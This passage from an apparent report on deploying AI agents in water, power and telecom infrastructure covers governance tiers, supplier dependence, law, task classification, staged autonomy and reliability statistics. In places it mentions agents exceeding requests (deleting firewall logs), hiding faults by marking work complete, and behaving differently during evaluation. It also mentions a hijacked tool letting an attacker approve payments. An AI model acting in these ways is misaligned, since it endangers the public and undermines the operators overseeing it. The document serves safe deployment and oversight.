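An infrastructure operator would need to change SEEK's permission rule before adopting it. At a job marketplace like SEEK, an employee's access is mostly to information, whereas a control engineer may be able to open circuit breakers across a region, and an agent that inherited her access could do the same. SEEK itself warns against treating agents as equivalent to human users, so an employee's access should be only an upper limit on what an agent can access.

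Distributed supervision also requires departments to see what their agents are doing. Schmitz and colleagues advise designers not to assume they can observe a whole process, because many agencies still combine old computer systems with manual work. Plants have the same problem where older equipment keeps no log. A department there may need to keep a person in the process simply because no software can record what happened.

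### Agents from several organisations

A central team can stop its own company's agents but not another company's. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia divide deployments into three tiers according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. In singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. In federated governance, several organisations agree on common rules while each governs its own agents. In an open environment, agents interact under no common authority.

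Suppose a storm cuts the mains power to forty mobile masts, which switch to batteries. At first the mobile operator uses only its own agents. One estimates how long each battery will last, and another turns down equipment to save power. If the second agent shuts off a mast that serves a hospital, the operator can stop the agent, read both agents' logs, change their instructions and turn the mast back on.

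The mobile operator's agent then asks an agent at the electricity company to reconnect the most important masts first. The two companies have signed rules for these requests, so this is federated governance. If the electricity company's agent puts the masts near the bottom of its list, the mobile operator can correct its own request and use whatever complaint procedure the rules provide. It can't stop the other agent, and it can read that agent's logs only if the rules allow it. The companies' interests also differ. The electricity company has pumping stations and hospitals to reconnect, and every customer has a reason to exaggerate how urgent its request is.

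Meanwhile, thousands of customers' personal agents start reporting faults to the mobile operator over the internet. Some reports are duplicates and some are false, and the operator has no agreement with whoever runs the agents. It can check reports against its own alarms, limit how many it accepts or close the channel. But it cannot correct a stranger's agent, and may not be able to find out whose it is. No single operator can provide better protection at this tier. Reid and colleagues think it depends on organisations voluntarily adopting shared standards and building public infrastructure for them, such as a way to verify an agent's identity.

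After the storm, it may be hard to say who was at fault. Even if each agent followed its instructions, their combined decisions could still have cut off the hospital's mobile signal. Companies that let their agents deal with one another should therefore agree beforehand on who keeps which records and who pays for what.

An operator chooses its tier by deciding where to connect its agents, so the mobile operator could have telephoned the electricity company instead. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely set out to make agents coordinate with one another, even within a single business. Coding was an exception, since commercial coding agents already start helper agents to work on parts of a task.

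Buying an agent can also reduce an operator's control. Under singular governance, the organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the systems they run on. If a supplier can change the agent's instructions or replace its model, the operator lacks some of that control, even when no other company's agent is involved.

### Dependence on model suppliers

Operators can now obtain agents without technical staff of their own. Reid and colleagues mention services from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, as well as specialist companies that sell agents for a single purpose such as customer service. A specialist may rent its model from a larger developer, so the operator depends on a company it has no contract with.

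The company that supplies a model can withdraw it for reasons unrelated to the operator. In 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DeBardeleben recounts that Anthropic briefly suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. After the government lifted the restriction, Fable returned worldwide, but Mythos initially returned only to approved US organisations. An operator whose fault-finding agent ran on either model would have lost access to that model, even if the agent was working well.

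Governments may gain more direct powers over AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Such an order could protect the public from a dangerous model but also stop an agent that a utility relies on.

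Relying on the same few models can also cause failures to happen together. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one agent's specification reappears in every copy, which has no real equivalent among employees who think independently. Companies that share a model could face the same problem. If the mobile operator and the electricity company both use it, a faulty update could affect both during the storm, when they most need each other.

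An operator can avoid some of this by using an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to run on their own computers. The developer can't switch off a copy the operator already has, but the operator might still come under pressure to remove it. On 20 November 2026, two congressional committee chairmen released a report urging the removal of Chinese open-weight models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection* page. The recommendation does not bind private operators.

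An agent register should list the model each agent runs on as well as the company that sold the agent. Otherwise, when a model becomes unavailable, the operator will learn which agents have stopped working only when something goes wrong.

### Legal duties

Sector rules still apply when an operator hands work to an agent, although many predate agents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their contracts for computing services, consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function. A bank whose agent runs on a rented model would normally have to include that service in its register.

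The EU's NIS2 Directive works through national laws and covers sectors including energy, transport, water and health. It makes senior managers responsible for approving and overseeing cybersecurity measures. Companies must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. The directive has no exemption for incidents that an agent causes.

In the US, security standards for the main power grid require companies to remove a departing employee's remote access to their more important systems within 24 hours. The standards describe this duty in terms of individuals, so a power company that wants to apply it to AI agents has to decide for itself what counts as an agent's departure.

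The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of such a component, and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that monitors water pressure and closes a valve to protect the pipes could well be high-risk, while one that summarises maintenance reports probably would not be.

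An operator that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them. An operator that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk job the supplier did not intend may count as the system's provider, and would then have to document the design and show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

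These high-risk duties don't apply yet. For infrastructure they were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses described above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

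US federal measures have so far imposed few direct duties on private operators that use AI agents. Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a review of policy in Washington, describes an executive order of 2 June that lets developers volunteer their most advanced models for government review before release. The order provides for binding security directives, but these apply to federal systems. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are to get wider access to defensive AI tools.

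The AI INSIGHT Act, which Representative Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, introduced in November 2026, is the bill that most closely addresses the agent life cycle. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that it would require federal agencies to identify the agents on their networks, monitor them and control their access. According to ExecutiveGov, Van Epps said agencies would be able to limit each agent to the access its job requires and shut it off if necessary. CISA would provide guidance and technical help. The bill covers federal civilian systems, so it would impose no new duty on privately owned utilities. But companies that build these controls for agencies might also sell them to utilities.

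The Stop Rogue AI Act would apply more widely but be less binding. It would direct NIST to write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push federal contractors to meet them when bidding for new work. Axios also describes a Senate bill that would have independent bodies vet companies that sell agents. This vetting could help small operators.

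Some work on standards has begun without a new law. In February 2026, NIST started an initiative on AI agent standards that includes research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The initiative supports industry-led standards, which operators could ignore unless a regulator or a contract required them.

Congress has little time left to pass the AI INSIGHT Act. The House committee announced it on 18 November, and the committee's own list of developments shows no further step by 3 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that Congress has not passed by then lapse, and Van Epps would have to reintroduce his as a member of the minority.

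## Choosing which tasks an agent may do

The EU AI Act distinguishes between an agent that closes a valve and one that summarises reports, even if both run on the same model. An operator has to sort its tasks in the same way but much more finely, because the Act leaves the operator to decide whether an agent should reschedule a pump. The operator can also decide against using an agent, and ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies point out that simplifying or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

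### Four questions about a task

Governments and researchers recommend criteria that amount to four questions: how bad the worst plausible outcome is, whether staff can undo the action, how long they have to correct it, and whether they can check the result.

ASD's ACSC recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to estimate at first because nobody has a failure rate for a new agent in a particular plant. It is more cautious to start from the worst plausible outcome and consider likelihood once test results are available.

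Staff can't always undo an action by reversing the setting that was changed. If a valve was opened, for example, they can close it but can't bring back the water that went through it. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Singapore's framework suggests requiring human intervention before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data. The framework also gives the example of a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as its median distance. This choice is reversible but unusual enough to justify asking someone. A water utility could likewise require an agent to ask staff before running a pump for twice its median hours.

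The time to correct a mistake is shorter than it first appears, because staff have to notice the mistake before they can fix it:

$$T_{\text{spare}} = T_{\text{harm}} - T_{\text{notice}} - T_{\text{fix}}$$

Here $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the action to serious harm, $T_{\text{notice}}$ is how long staff take to notice, and $T_{\text{fix}}$ is how long the repair takes. Suppose an agent wrongly stops the pumps that fill a reservoir holding ten hours' supply. An alarm sounds after six hours, and staff need one hour to restart the pumps, which leaves three hours to spare. If the level sensor is stuck, the alarm never sounds and the town may run out of water before anyone notices.

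Some tasks happen too fast for a person to intervene. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI and robots in critical infrastructure, assigns these to fully automatic systems with built-in safety limits. One of its examples is balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, which is also too fast for a language model. Agents are better suited to slower tasks, where people also have time to intervene.

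Checking an agent's work is easiest when a program can do it. Reid and colleagues say that agents struggle most in fields without a quick check, such as law, where a qualified person has to assess the answer, and long-range planning, where there is no correct plan to compare with.

An operator has to consider the four answers together. A severe outcome is less worrying if staff have days to prevent it and a reliable way to notice it coming. If the outcome is severe and irreversible, a check that reveals the mistake only afterwards does little to help.

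### Four tasks at a water utility

Suppose a small utility treats river water with chlorine and pumps it to a reservoir above a town. It is considering an agent for four tasks.

| Task | Worst plausible outcome | Can staff undo it? | Time to correct it | Can staff check the result? | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising shift logs | The next shift misses an unfinished repair | Yes, until someone relies on the summary | Minutes to hours | Yes, against the log | Advisory |
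| Drafting maintenance orders | A technician opens equipment that still has power | Yes, until work starts | Hours to days | Yes, if the reader knows the equipment | Human approval of every order |
| Changing pump schedules | The reservoir runs low and the town loses pressure | Mostly | Hours | Water level quickly, wear only later | Human approval, then perhaps closed-loop within narrow limits |
| Changing chlorine dosing | People drink unsafe water | No | Minutes to hours | Only with an independent measurement | Advisory, with no access to the dosing controls |

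The agent that summarises logs needs only read access to them. Its most dangerous mistake is to leave something out, such as a note that a technician has left a bypass valve open. The next shift could find the note by reading the whole log, but then the summary would save no time. The utility can reduce the risk by having the agent link each statement to its log entry and by keeping the spoken handover between shifts. Nobody needs to approve each summary, since it changes no equipment, but approval would be needed if a second agent used the summaries to order repairs.

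An agent can save any number of draft maintenance orders without harming anyone, but a maintenance planner should issue them. If the order for a pump repair leaves out the instruction to disconnect the power, the technician could be killed. A planner who knows the pump can spot the missing step and usually has at least a few hours to do so. The planner should also close the orders, because an agent that marks an unfinished repair as complete would hide a fault.

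The pump schedule is more attractive to automate because the utility could save money by pumping at night, when electricity is cheaper, and the best hours change with demand. If the agent chose badly, it could leave the reservoir low before the morning peak, and the low pressure could let dirty water into leaking pipes. However, engineers can simulate a schedule beforehand and watch the reservoir level afterwards. They should approve each schedule at first. If the agent does well in tests, the utility could let it move pump starts by up to half an hour while the reservoir is at least 60% full. Separate software would reject anything outside those limits, and would also need to limit how often each pump starts, to prevent extra wear.

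This permission should apply only during normal operation. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems cope with variation resembling their past data but can become unpredictable in a new kind of crisis. They would leave strategic decisions in a crisis to people. The utility could therefore return the agent to an advisory role when a water main bursts. For normal operation, Sharma and Pursiainen favour having people supervise the system rather than approve each action. Their paper is conceptual and reports no trial results, so it is a weak reason to skip the approval stage.

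Chlorine dosing is probably the easiest of the four tasks to calculate, but the agent should have the least freedom there. Too little chlorine can leave dangerous germs alive, and although staff can correct the dose within minutes, they cannot recall water that people have already drunk. If the chlorine sensor starts to read too high, the agent will lower the dose until the reading looks normal, even though the water may then have too little chlorine. Human approval would add little protection, since the engineer would see the same false reading unless she tested a sample herself.

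An ordinary dosing controller can make this mistake too, but engineers can give it a fixed minimum dose and test how it responds. The utility should leave the dosing to that controller. The agent could still compare sensor readings with laboratory results and customer complaints, and suggest that someone test the water. This division of work is consistent with advice from CISA and its partners against using language models for safety decisions in operational technology.

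### The Five Eyes advice

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, contains a stricter official limit. ASD's ACSC wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the US, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and mainly covers agents built on language models and used in IT environments. For governance in operational technology, it refers readers to CISA's separate principles.

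The agencies group the risks into five classes:

- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In one example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and can then approve payments.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure choices when staff set up a system. They might connect an unvetted component, or check an agent's permissions only when it starts.
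- **Behaviour risks** include unexpected ways of pursuing a goal and obedience to harmful requests. Someone asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs.
- **Structural risks** come from connections between agents and tools. One agent's invented answer becomes another's input, and the error spreads.
- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can work out which agent or design choice caused a wrong payment.

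The agencies advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but they don't define low risk. Yet they begin the same document by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, and support mission-critical capabilities. Later they recommend that high-stakes actions need agreement among several agents as well as a person's approval, which would be unnecessary if agents never handled such actions.

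The agencies probably mean low-risk work as a starting point, although an operator who reads only the introduction would find a flat prohibition. They recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy gradually, and reducing both after failures. In their conclusion, they tell organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks.

There is a good case for taking the prohibition literally. According to ASD's ACSC, current evaluation methods are so limited that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation. An operator that can't find out beforehand how an agent will fail can at least choose tasks where failure does little damage. A simple rule is also useful to a small waterworks without AI specialists, and it makes it harder for a manager who wants the savings to rate every task as moderate.

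However, a literal reading would exclude a lot of useful work. Even the utility's shift logs may describe faults that an attacker could exploit, so summarising them might count as sensitive. Working without an agent also carries risk, because a tired engineer may miss a fault that an agent would have pointed out. The agencies don't compare this risk with the risk of using an agent.

The larger problem is that their limit applies to whole tasks, whether the agent advises or acts. An agent that reschedules pumps without approval could do more damage than one that suggests a chlorine test, even though the chlorine task is more dangerous, because the agent suggesting the test can't change the dose. The limit makes sense for closed-loop use, but operators can reasonably be more permissive with advice, as long as the person receiving it has the time and knowledge to disagree.

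### How freely deployed agents work

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available figures on how much freedom developers give their agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents and carried out 20 case studies, interviewing teams for 30 to 90 minutes. The main results come from 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so many of the percentages are based on fewer than 86 responses.

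Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent ran at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The number of steps is a poor measure of danger, because an agent can open the wrong valve in one step or make ten database queries without hurting anyone. The figures also don't record what the person did. Some may have approved an action, while others may only have read the answer and asked for something else.

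In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had laid out the sequence of work beforehand. One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't choose a different goal. Only one team allowed unrestricted exploration, and that was inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach live systems.

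Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates computer failures, writes a bug report and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. This use is advisory, like that of DOCOMO's fault-finding system. Three other teams used sandboxes or simulations. One of these teams has an agent that converts code and tests it in a copy of the real system, and the new code goes live only after software has verified it. Deutsche Telekom's antenna agents have more freedom than most of these, but their task is narrow and engineers can soon measure the effect on the network.

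Developers also tended to choose tasks that didn't need a quick response. Two-thirds of those asked could wait minutes or longer, often because a person would have taken much longer. Their methods for checking the agent's output were less satisfactory. Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on people to evaluate the output, and 15 of the 20 case-study teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. The insurance team learned about some mistakes only from later financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

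The study is useful to infrastructure operators mainly as a description of cautious engineering. None of the 20 cases involved running a power grid, waterworks or nuclear plant. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields in the survey. About half of the agents served the organisation's own employees, who could often correct a mistake before it reached a customer. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events about agents and concentrated on systems that had reached users, so projects that failed earlier are largely missing. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed rates.

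It is also unclear how long developers will keep such short limits. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, think the limits reflect what models could not yet do. They gave agents 150 customer-service tasks at a simulated online shop, and the best model they tried in December 2025 failed about 40%. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so that failure rate is out of date.

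Pan and colleagues found reasons for the limits other than weak models, so better models alone don't justify relaxing them. Some teams had too few test cases, while others had to fit agents into old computer systems with their own security rules. A utility without test cases for its pumps, for example, would still lack them after switching to a better model. Pan and colleagues suggest that frequent human involvement may remain a deliberate design choice even as models improve.

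### Widening autonomy in stages

An operator that wants to give an agent more freedom needs a way to decide how much and when. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published on 21 November 2025 by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sets out one scheme with four levels, which AWS calls scopes. A companion page, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, uses a meeting scheduler as an example to explain them, and they apply equally well to the utility's pump agent.

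| AWS scope | Meeting scheduler | Pump agent | Form of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Suggests free times | Suggests a schedule | Advisory |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Sends invitations after a person approves | Loads a schedule after an engineer approves | Human approval |
| 3. Supervised agency | Books a meeting when someone asks | Changes the schedule when someone asks | Closed-loop |
| 4. Full agency | Reads in meeting notes that people want to meet, and books it | Notices a change in electricity prices and reschedules | Closed-loop |

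AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* is most useful to an operator for its test of when an agent moves from scope 2 to scope 3. If an agent can change anything without a person approving that specific change, it belongs in scope 3 or higher. An agent is therefore in scope 3 or higher if an engineer approves "tonight's pumping" without seeing the start times.

The boundary between scopes 3 and 4 is less clear. AWS says that a person starts the work in scope 3, while a scope 4 agent starts by itself. Yet its examples of scope 3 include systems that respond automatically to security events. An agent that restarts a mobile network node after an alarm could fit either scope. An operator would do better to record both what may start the agent and what the agent may change.

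The scopes also don't account for the consequences of failure. A scheduler that books the wrong meeting and a pump agent that empties a reservoir could both be in scope 3. An operator therefore needs to use the four questions to set the highest scope it will allow for each task. The utility's dosing agent would stay in scope 1 however well it performed. AWS advises regulated organisations to gain experience with approved actions before allowing more autonomy. This advice is sensible, and somewhat more persuasive because AWS sells the services agents run on.

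Singapore's national framework, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, is organised differently. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the digital development ministry, lists four areas of work:

1. choosing suitable uses and limiting the agent's powers
2. deciding where a person must approve
3. applying technical controls
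4. preparing users through transparency and training

These stages apply to individual actions within a task. An agent might act by itself for most of a task and need approval at one dangerous step. The utility would therefore decide which schedule changes need an engineer's approval, instead of assigning the whole agent to one stage.

Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* explains that the national framework refers organisations to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk Capability Framework* for sample controls. The GovTech framework comes from the responsible AI team at the government's technology agency, which works on how the government itself builds and uses AI. A utility could take the decision points from the national framework and the controls from GovTech's.

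*Agentic AI in OT*, by Krans and Idzikowski (2026) of ACS, an engineering company that builds control systems, describes a slower progression for industrial equipment. In the first phase, agents monitor equipment and report problems. An agent might notice that a machine fails after a certain number of cycles, regardless of its age, and recommend changing the maintenance schedule to match. Next, engineers try an agent's recommendations on a digital twin, a computer model of the equipment. Finally, the agent changes the control logic by itself while the equipment is running.

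That last step goes further than the pump agent would, since the pump agent would move start times within limits that engineers had tested. An agent that rewrites control logic could change those limits. Krans and Idzikowski expect people to keep overseeing hazardous equipment even if agents become very reliable, because a mathematical model that works in normal conditions can fail at physical extremes.

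They judge that most industrial deployments are still in the first phase. They offer no survey to support this, but it fits the uses GE Vernova described. They also warn that engineers and plant staff are already experimenting with AI tools without clear rules from their organisations. Actual use on the plant floor may therefore be ahead of a company's official stage.

All these schemes are advice, and none comes with a study comparing operators who followed it with operators who didn't. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include validated deployment and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, and acknowledge that the evidence for them varies considerably. An operator should therefore decide before a trial what test results would justify the next stage, and who outside the department has to accept them. Otherwise the department may advance the agent just because several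 months have passed without incident.

The organisation should also decide what would reduce the agent's autonomy. At the utility, if a single schedule took the reservoir below its agreed minimum, the agent could need human approval again until engineers had found the cause. A change of model, or the addition of a pump that the agent had never controlled, could also return it to human approval.

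## Testing an agent before use and after every change

Before the water utility lets its pump agent change a schedule, it needs test results that justify doing so. It can collect them in five stages, starting with past cases whose outcomes the engineers know and ending with the agent running real pumps within narrow limits.

| Stage | What to measure | What should stop progress | What it cannot reveal |
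|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Good answers, with dangerous ones counted separately | A dangerous answer in any critical case | How the plant would have responded to a different choice |
| Simulation | Broken limits, and recovery from faults that engineers create | A broken safety limit, or a result nobody can explain | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Shadow running | Unsafe proposals, disagreements with staff, late or missing data | An unsafe proposal, or disagreements that nobody has settled | The consequences of the agent's own actions |
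| Advisory use | Advice that staff reject, and the results of advice they follow | Repeated corrections of the same kind | What the agent would do if nobody corrected it |
| Limited closed-loop use | Reversed actions, staff interventions, effects on the service | Any breach of an agreed limit | Behaviour outside those limits, and slow damage |

### From old cases to live pumps

A recorded case contains the information that staff had at one moment, such as the reservoir level and the alarms, and the answers that engineers would accept. The utility should run each case many times, since a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. An agent that handles a burst main correctly nine times in ten would probably pass a single run. The utility should also withhold some cases from the people who write the agent's instructions, because they might otherwise adjust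 the wording until the agent passes only those cases.

In *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an agent, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) warn that an average score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors. If the pump agent gets 98 of 100 cases right and both failures involve a stuck level sensor, the utility has found a dangerous weakness despite the high average.

The log of a past day records only how the reservoir behaved under the schedule that engineers chose. If the agent would have started the pumps two hours later, engineers can use a simulator to estimate the resulting water level. They can also simulate faults that they would never cause in a working plant. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend stress tests and tests at the edge of normal operation. They also want evidence that an agent can detect when conditions are outside its intended range and then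 fall back to safe behaviour.

An agent may still pass its tests because the simulator is wrong. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a Chinese grid company's research institute, describes how this can happen in power-grid studies. The simulated network may have the wrong connections, or someone may have mixed up units. A power-flow calculation gives steady voltages and line loads, but it can't show whether the grid would stay stable after a sudden fault. An agent could therefore pass every power-flow test with a switching plan that causes a blackout when a line fails. Meng and colleagues want researchers to keep failed runs as well as successful ones so that reviewers can look for such errors.

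US utilities may be able to get help with such tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a test environment for language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology. The department developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Ordinary benchmarks make models easy to compare by giving them all the same fixed problems, but an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it works in.

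Stormbreaker's users can change one or more of these and measure the effect, which the department calls configuration transfer. In limit discovery, they make a scenario harder until the model fails. A utility might start with one failed sensor, then add a second and a delayed alarm, to learn how many faults its agent can handle at once.

Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, a testbed at the same laboratory. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model to Mjölnir to measure how easily an attacker could make it behave unsafely or reveal private data. Neither announcement includes results for any agent, so it is unclear how well success in these environments predicts success on a real grid.

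In shadow running, the agent receives live data, and software records its proposals without carrying them out. This exposes problems that clean test data can hide, such as a sensor that drops out every night. Engineers can compare the agent's schedule with the one they used. Where the two differ, someone should judge both without knowing which one the agent produced, because engineers may favour their own. Agreement doesn't prove that the agent was right, since the engineers may have relied on the same faulty sensor.

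During shadow running, the agent's proposals never affect the reservoir, so engineers can't see how it would handle the results of its own decisions. If the agent proposes starting the pumps at 2 a.m. but the engineers start them at 3, the agent will find the water still falling at 2.30. From then on, it is responding to the engineers' decisions. Shadow running also can't test the agent's response to an emergency unless one happens during the run. If a certain kind of emergency happens once a year on average, a three-month run has only about a 22% chance of including one.

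When an agent only gives advice, engineers can record why they reject a recommendation. Two rejections because the agent ignored a closed valve matter more than ten over the layout of the schedule. A low rejection rate could mean that the advice is good or that engineers have stopped checking it, so the utility should also look at what happened when they followed it.

After a period in which engineers approve each schedule, the agent could start changing schedules by itself at one reservoir during working hours. This is the first stage at which its full cycle runs on real equipment without a person correcting it, so engineers can see how it responds to its own mistakes. The results apply only to that reservoir and those hours. If the utility then gave the agent control of twenty reservoirs, a mistake that was minor at one could start every pump at once and overload the local electricity supply.

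### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. If it fails with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

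If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs the bound is 1%, since an agent that fails on average once in every 100 runs has about a 5% chance of completing all 300. At 50 actions a day, an agent with that failure rate would fail about once every two days. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show it. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a year, a utility would need about 55,000 runs without a failure, or three years' worth of actions.

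The pump agent makes one schedule a day, so 300 days of shadow running would take about ten months. Recorded cases are much quicker to run, but repeating the same 30 cases ten times does not give 300 independent trials. A failure also resets the count. If engineers rewrite the agent's instructions after run 200, they can't add the earlier successes to the later ones, because they have changed the agent.

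### What safety standards require

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a plant automatically. It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calculated how much failure-free operation is needed to claim each level with 95% confidence.

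| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

For an agent that works all day, 300 clean runs do not meet SIL 2, though a supplier might claim from these figures that they do. The per-demand limits are for functions that a plant needs at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, while a function in frequent use has to meet the hourly limits. An agent that fails on 1% of 50 daily actions has about 2,000 times the hourly failure rate allowed at SIL 1. One agent would need 34 years of clean operation to support even SIL 1, the standard's lowest level, as *IEC 61508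 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains.

The comparison is rough, because the limits apply to dangerous failures of a whole safety function, including its sensors and valves, and many of an agent's mistakes would be harmless. Ladkin also points out that IEC 61508 sets no explicit numerical limits for software alone. The standard treats software failures as resulting from design faults rather than random breakdowns. Even so, the gap is far too large for a few months of tests to close.

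The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI, according to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university text. One reason is that engineers can't review a trained model as they would review ordinary code.

A technical report by ISO/IEC (2024) covers both using AI inside safety functions and using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. Its approach is still developing, and a draft ISO/IEC specification with examples of application was open for comment until April 2026. For the utility, conventional protection is the better choice. A separate level switch could start the pumps whenever the reservoir ran low, whatever the agent had scheduled, and engineers could test the switch against the standard. The agent's mistakes would then mostly cost money rather than endanger the supply.

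### Where the calculation breaks down

The upper bound of $3/n$ is valid only under strict conditions, which Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out for safety software. Agents can easily break four of them:

- **The inputs must follow the same distribution as in the tests.** An agent tested in winter will meet different demand in summer. New equipment may also send alarms in wording the agent has never received.
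- **The probability of failure must stay constant.** A model update can change it overnight.
- **Nothing may carry over from one run to the next.** If an agent saves a wrong note in its memory on Monday, it may get every schedule wrong until someone deletes the note.
- **Observers must detect every failure.** A schedule that slowly wears out a pump will look like a success for months.

Ladkin and Littlewood show how strict the condition on inputs is with an example of software that has a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The software looks reliable because its past records don't contain that combination. At a new plant that occasionally sends those inputs, it fails each time. Nobody has a list of the inputs that would make a language model fail, and an attacker may be looking for them. A failure rate measured in normal operation is therefore a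 poor guide to how the agent would behave under attack.

Developers can also be wrong about what their software depends on. In another case from Ladkin and Littlewood, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. A utility could run a similar test in simulation by cutting off each of the agent's data sources in turn.

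An operator can come closer to meeting these conditions by clearing the agent's memory between tasks and choosing test cases from every season. If the conditions still don't hold, the true failure rate could be higher than the 1% figure from 300 clean runs.

### Agents that companies can build but not verify

Industrial firms have faced a similar problem in software engineering. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies, for more than 45 minutes on average. They placed each company on a six-level scale by its most advanced use of language models in production.

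| Level | Use of language models | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Individual use | Staff use tools that the company has not provided | 0 |
| 1. AI assistants | The company provides tools that help with tasks such as writing code | 7 |
| 2. Task agents | Agents do specific, limited tasks such as reviewing code | 4 |
| 3. Collaborative AI | Agents share out subtasks across stages of development, and people coordinate them | 1 |
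| 4. System builders | Agents produce complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5. Self-optimising AI | Agents monitor, repair and regenerate software by themselves | 0 |

In four of the companies, agents did more in experiments than in production. One of these, which worked under safety regulation, had built a chain of agents that broke malfunctions down into scenarios, rated their severity and drafted a table of requirements. Using the chain for safety work would have required documented limits on its behaviour, which the company couldn't provide because the output varied.

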